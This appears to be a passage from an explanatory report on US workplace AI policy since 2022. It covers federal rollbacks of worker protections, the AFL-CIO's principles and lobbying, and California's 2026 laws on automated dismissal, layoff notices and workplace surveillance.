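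Unions had a particular interest in guidance from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the right to organize. In October 2022, the same month as the Blueprint, its general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, issued a memo proposing that the Board presume an employer had broken the law if its surveillance and automated management, taken together, would tend to deter a reasonable employee from activity such as organizing. Abruzzo was describing what she would argue as the Board's chief prosecutor, and the Board had not adopted her proposal when the acting general counsel, William Cowen, rescinded the memo in February 2025. Spying on union activity remained illegal under the National Labor Relations Act, but unions lost an official who wanted to extend that rule to new technology.

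### The laws that remain, and who enforces them

Cooley reminded employers that Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act still applied to decisions made with AI. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal law on wages and hours, also still applied when employers used AI to track their workers.

But federal enforcement has changed. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. In September the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested on disparate impact alone. The 2026 moves against the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, continued this policy.

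A woman rejected by the hypothetical hiring tool that passed fewer women than men can still sue under Title VII, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991 and no president can remove it by order. But she would probably have to sue without the EEOC's help. The employer or its vendor has the figures that would support her case, while she sees only her own rejection. If she had evidence of intentional discrimination, the change in policy would not affect her claim.

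### The administration's reasons

Trump's advisers saw Biden's AI policy as a threat to American companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) called Executive Order 14110 "dangerous" and argued that its "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" would stifle innovation and weaken the country's technological lead. Executive Order 14179 added that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas."

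The argument about burdens is somewhat persuasive against the safety reporting that Biden required of AI developers. It is less persuasive against the worker measures, since the Labor Department's principles were voluntary and OMB's memo bound only federal agencies.

The argument about ideology explains more. In Executive Order 14148, Trump complained that diversity policies had replaced "hard work, merit, and equality" with a "preferential hierarchy." From this point of view, an employer that adjusts a hiring tool to pass more women puts group balance ahead of merit. That could happen if the adjusted tool were worse at identifying good workers. But the Blueprint recommended choosing the fairer of two equally accurate tools, and an employer that does so sacrifices no merit.

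The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Ghavi and Katsuki (2025), in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, described its strategic focus as keeping a competitive edge over China. They listed empowering American workers through new jobs and industrial breakthroughs among its guiding principles. Like the Blueprint, the plan is not binding, as TechRepublic's *White House Rescinds Biden AI Plan, Unveils Trump’s AI Action Initiatives* pointed out.

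For workers, the plan recommended training in AI skills, retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, and research into AI's effects on employment. In August the Department of Labor (2025) encouraged states to spend federal workforce grants on AI literacy. These measures could help workers replaced by AI but would do little for those unfairly dismissed by software, because the plan proposed no limits on workplace surveillance, no human review of dismissals and no role for collective bargaining. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute had made much the same objection to the Senate in 2024.

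Labor advocates harshly criticized the policy change. In the National Employment Law Project's *Trump’s rollback of AI guardrails leaves US workers at real risk*, Josh Boxerman, the group's government affairs manager, said the rollback "strips out consideration of civil rights, job quality and the impact on workers." That is a fair description of the withdrawal of the Labor Department's guidance, but a less accurate one of OMB's new memo, which still requires agencies to consider civil rights. Some of the criticism also makes the earlier protections sound stronger than they were. Most private employers had been free to ignore the Biden administration's AI principles, and the more serious loss for their workers was the EEOC's retreat from enforcing a law that binds employers.

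Cooley expected states and cities to fill the gap Washington had left. The administration later also targeted state AI laws, with an executive order that Pillsbury described as a strategy to challenge and preempt them.

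## The campaign for enforceable rules since 2025

Since 2025, the AFL-CIO's campaign for enforceable rules on AI has achieved more in the states than in Washington. As the federation wanted, Congress has rejected attempts to block state AI laws, but it has not passed the worker protections the federation asked for. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI and surveillance at work on September 30, 2026. One of them requires a person to check the evidence before an employer dismisses someone based mainly on software output.

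### The federation's own principles

The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 15, 2025) sets out eight principles for protecting workers. It does not mention the Blueprint, but it includes a counterpart to each of the Blueprint's five principles. The federation wants employers to test AI systems before and during use, and it wants a ban on systems that exclude people because of race, gender, age, disability or other protected characteristics. It also wants workers to know what data their employer collects about them and to get explanations they can understand. It wants a person to review automated decisions, and it wants workers to be able to appeal those on scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing.

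On discrimination, the Blueprint is much more exacting. The federation did not mention proxies, disparity tests or choosing the fairer of two equally accurate tools. But it added several demands that the Blueprint lacks:

- collective bargaining over new technology, and protection against employers who use AI to break unions;
- advance notice of job losses, with income support and retraining;
- consent and payment for creative workers whose work companies use to train AI;
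- a right for workers to override an AI system's decision, using their professional judgment, without retaliation;
- legal liability for employers and AI companies that harm workers, with "significant financial penalties."

Like the Blueprint, the principles are not binding. They can affect an employer only if they become part of a statute, regulation or contract, and the federation has tried to get them into all three.

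### Letters to Washington

In Congress, the federation first had to defend states' power to regulate AI. In June 2025 the Senate was considering a budget bill that would have banned states from passing or enforcing AI laws for ten years. According to the Transportation Trades Department's *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*, the AFL-CIO and 29 other labor organizations asked senators to remove the ban. (The AFL-CIO counted 32 others.) The organizations argued that states were responding to real harms, including "worker surveillance and algorithmic firing," and were the "last line of defense" while Congress failed to regulate AI.

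Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then offered a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years. In a letter of June 30, the AFL-CIO (2025) called it "dangerously worse than the original version" and urged senators to strike the ban altogether. The Senate did so by 99 votes to 1. Because the ban would also have blocked state laws on deepfakes and other matters unrelated to employment, the margin does not measure support for workers' rights. But the vote gave the AFL-CIO a strong argument in November, when it wrote to House members to oppose using the annual defense bill for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law (AFL-CIO, 2025). Congress again declined to preempt the states.

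Two later letters asked for new protections. *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, describes one to the Trump administration from Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican. They presented the federation's principles as a roadmap and asked the administration to write "worker-centered guardrails" into federal AI policy, guidance and procurement, and to include unions in making policy.

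The letter shows that the principles have some Republican support. But it asked for executive action, which a later president could undo, and procurement rules would apply only to companies that sell to the government.

The second letter went to Congress on April 29, 2026 (Elletson, 2026, *Unions Ask Congress To Enact Worker-Friendly AI Legislation*). The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) gives the text. The institute, a think tank that focuses on workers' pay and conditions, led the effort with the AFL-CIO Technology Institute and two other groups, and the AFL-CIO also signed. The organizations wanted a federal baseline of protection for workers in every state, but insisted that it be "a floor, not a ceiling," so that states could go further. They praised members of Congress who had introduced bills on civil rights and workplace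 surveillance, but did not endorse any particular bill.

### California's new laws

The federation was meanwhile putting more effort into the states. In the fall of 2025 it launched the Workers First Initiative on AI, which included a push for state laws. The AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* describes a 2026 press conference in Sacramento, where Shuler appeared with labor leaders from California, Iowa, Nevada, Georgia and North Carolina. They warned that any candidate who wanted working people's support had to back AI guardrails.

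California had nearly enacted such a law the year before. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, the "No Robo Bosses" Act (SB 7) would have required employers to notify applicants and workers when they used AI in workplace decisions, and would have banned some uses. The legislature passed it in September 2025, but Newsom vetoed it the next month, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even innocuous tools. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) records that the veto stood.

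Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, came back with a narrower bill, SB 947. Newsom signed it along with three others on workplace AI and surveillance:

| Law | Main requirement | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | A person must corroborate discipline or dismissal based mainly on an automated system | $500 per violation | July 1, 2027 |
| SB 951 | Mass layoff notices must identify jobs lost to AI | Up to $500 a day under the existing law on layoff notices | January 1, 2027 |
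| AB 1331 | No surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms | Up to $500 per violation | January 1, 2027 |
| AB 1883 | No AI surveillance tools that infer emotions or collect neural data | Up to $500 per violation | January 1, 2027 |

Only SB 947 sets its own start date. The January date for the others comes from California's general rule, which the law firm Wiley described in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

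The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as evaluations, work samples or witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

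The employer must also give the employee a plain-language written notice with the decision. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision, and name a contact for questions. On request, the employee can get a "meaningful, objective description" of the personal data the system used. The law also forbids employers from using these systems to infer protected characteristics or to predict and punish workers' exercise of their legal rights.

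The state Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. Once they show that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is $500 per violation. If an employer used software to wrongly dismiss 200 people and each dismissal counted as one violation, it would owe $100,000, which a large company could easily afford. The law also allows punitive damages and attorney's fees, which could raise the total.

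The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators weakened the bill. They removed a provision allowing workers to sue for damages and replaced a right to a copy of the last 12 months of data with a right to a description. They also changed "worker" to "employee" in most places and removed most references to "deactivation," the usual term for a gig platform cutting off a driver. The law therefore probably leaves out independent contractors, whom the Blueprint's protections were meant to cover "regardless of employment status." Its rules on human review and notice do not cover hiring either, so they would not help the woman rejected by the hypothetical hiring tool.

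The two surveillance laws are even narrower. GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) shows that the ban covers surveillance tools whether or not they use AI, but only in bathrooms. Employees may usually leave tracking devices outside, though the employer may record when they enter and leave. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), an employer may not use AI surveillance tools to judge whether a worker is angry or sad, but may use them to measure how fast the worker moves. The Blueprint went much further than either law, calling for no continuous monitoring in workplaces. The unions also gave ground on AB 1883, when amendments removed workers' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

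SB 951 addresses job losses, which the Blueprint did not, though it leaves employers free to replace workers. California already requires 60 days' notice of a mass layoff (50 or more employees at a covered site). According to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), a notice will also have to give the number and type of jobs lost substantially to AI or other automation, the tasks the technology will take over and the kind of system involved. The state must publish summaries of these notices and, by January 2028, report to the legislature on how AI is affecting hiring.

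In a statement published by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), the AFL-CIO's state body, Shuler called the laws "an essential step forward" but said there was "still a long way to go." In New Jersey, the state AFL-CIO is campaigning for a broader bill, the FAIR Act. It would cover hiring as well as firing, limit productivity quotas, require transparency audits and let workers and unions challenge automated systems. On September 30, the campaign was still asking supporters to help pass the bill (FAIR Act NJ, 2026).

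### What union contracts already provide

Unions can get rules on AI without legislation by writing them into their contracts. The best national evidence on how often they have done so comes from Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), by the Columbia University political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez. In January and February 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,634 union members whether their contracts required the employer to do any of six things, such as notifying workers before introducing new monitoring tools or letting them dispute decisions based on monitoring data.

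About 38 percent reported at least one such provision, 20 percent said they had none, and 42 percent did not know. If the members who gave an answer were right, the true share with some protection is between 38 and 80 percent. Advance notice was the most common provision, at 23 percent. The others ranged from 18 percent for an explanation of how the employer would use the data to 12 percent for the right to correct it. Most members who reported any provision had only one or two.

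Members with these provisions were more likely to report that they understood the tracking tools and had a say over technology at work. The survey cannot show that the contracts caused this, since unions with well-informed members may be better at winning such provisions. Workers in retail and manufacturing report above-average monitoring, but union members in those industries were among the least likely to report contract provisions on it.

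Unexpectedly, 51 percent of members with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported a provision, compared with 36 percent of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. The survey therefore showed no sign of steady progress in bargaining before the federation adopted its principles, and it came too early to show whether the principles have helped.

### What the dismissed warehouse worker could claim

Suppose the warehouse worker dismissed over a productivity score worked in California and lost the job after July 1, 2027. The employer would have violated SB 947, because the software issued the dismissal without review by a person. The employer might argue that the score came from a "calculator" or "database," which the law excludes, but software that turns scanner records into a rating looks more like the data analytics the law covers. The worker could complain to the Labor Commissioner, who could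 investigate, issue a citation and order temporary relief.

If a manager had reviewed the case, the outcome would be less certain. The law lets the reviewer corroborate a score with the same data that produced it, so a careless manager might check that the scanner had recorded the long pauses and approve the dismissal without asking about the broken conveyor. A manager who learned about the conveyor ought to conclude that that week's score was misleading. The employer could not then use that score, so there would no longer be three bad weeks in a row. But the employer could still dismiss the worker for being slow in the other two weeks, as long as a person corroborated those scores.

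SB 947 does not explicitly give the worker a right to sue or promise reinstatement. California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue on the state's behalf for some labor law penalties, might offer another route, though SB 947 does not mention it. An older California law may be more useful if the pauses were bathroom breaks. According to a California Senate Labor Committee analysis, it bars employers from punishing workers for missing a quota that leaves no time to use the bathroom or comply with safety rules.

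A union contract could give the worker more. Most union contracts allow dismissal only for just cause, and if an arbitrator found that the employer had ignored a broken conveyor, the arbitrator could usually order the employer to reinstate the worker with back pay. The contract might also include a right to dispute decisions based on monitoring data. But SB 947 allows unions to waive its protections if the contract explicitly waives them and provides "protection from algorithmic management." The law does not define how strong that protection must be, so a worker covered by a waiver would depend on what the union had negotiated.

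A nonunion worker in a state without such laws is in much the same position as in 2022, when the White House published the Blueprint.

### Productivity and the case for a national standard

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, as saying that progress often comes from "worker-replacing technologies," even though they sometimes eliminate jobs such as elevator operator. He predicted that the AFL-CIO's efforts to limit productivity gains from AI would "only lead to slower wage and economic growth," and urged unions to press for better programs for displaced workers instead.

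The objection is stronger against some union measures than others. In September 2026 Newsom also signed laws that bar California's public schools from using AI in place of employees and the state university system from replacing faculty with it. If AI could do some of that work well at lower cost, the public would lose the savings. Under SB 947, by contrast, an employer can still automate as many jobs as it likes. The law's main burden is the time managers spend reviewing dismissals, and a careful employer would spend some of that time anyway. There is less disagreement about displaced workers than Atkinson suggested, since the federation's principles also call for retraining and income support.

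The Trump administration has objected mainly to state AI laws. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump argued that 50 different sets of rules made compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He also argued that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on different groups. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the administration asked Congress for a single national standard in a legislative framework.

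The argument about compliance has some force, because if New Jersey passes the FAIR Act, a company with warehouses there and in California will have to follow two sets of rules on dismissals. The April letter's signatories replied that the order blocked state protections "while offering no federal alternative." That is a good objection to an order that only removes rules, but not to a uniform standard with strong protections for workers. The federal floor that the unions want would not end the patchwork of state rules, because states could still add their own requirements.

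The order also cannot override state laws by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that EPIC had contested every federal preemption move since the order. EPIC's claim about the president is well supported, since presidents have no general power to cancel state laws. Its claim about agencies is more debatable, because courts have allowed agencies to preempt state law when Congress has authorized them to do so.

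### The new Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, the main preemption proposal before Congress that year. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), it would override state laws on AI development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

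The AFL-CIO is not known to have taken a public position on the draft. Its earlier letters suggest that it would oppose any preemption of worker protections, since it rejected even a five-year ban. A law that preempted only rules for companies developing AI might not affect SB 947, which regulates employers that use it.

Congress did not settle the matter before the midterm elections. In late September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that only one AI measure, on electricity costs, had a plausible chance of passing before the vote. Shuler had announced in April that unions hoped to make AI an election issue (Ryan, 2026, *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says*). Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027.

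Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the election result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thought it could lead to a federal standard. Any new law will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw this as an opening for light regulation, which the administration has said it wants. Londono was writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors light regulation, but unions face the same vote requirements. Democratic leaders can keep a preemption bill from reaching a vote, but passing a federal version of SB 947 over Trump's veto would take many Republican votes.
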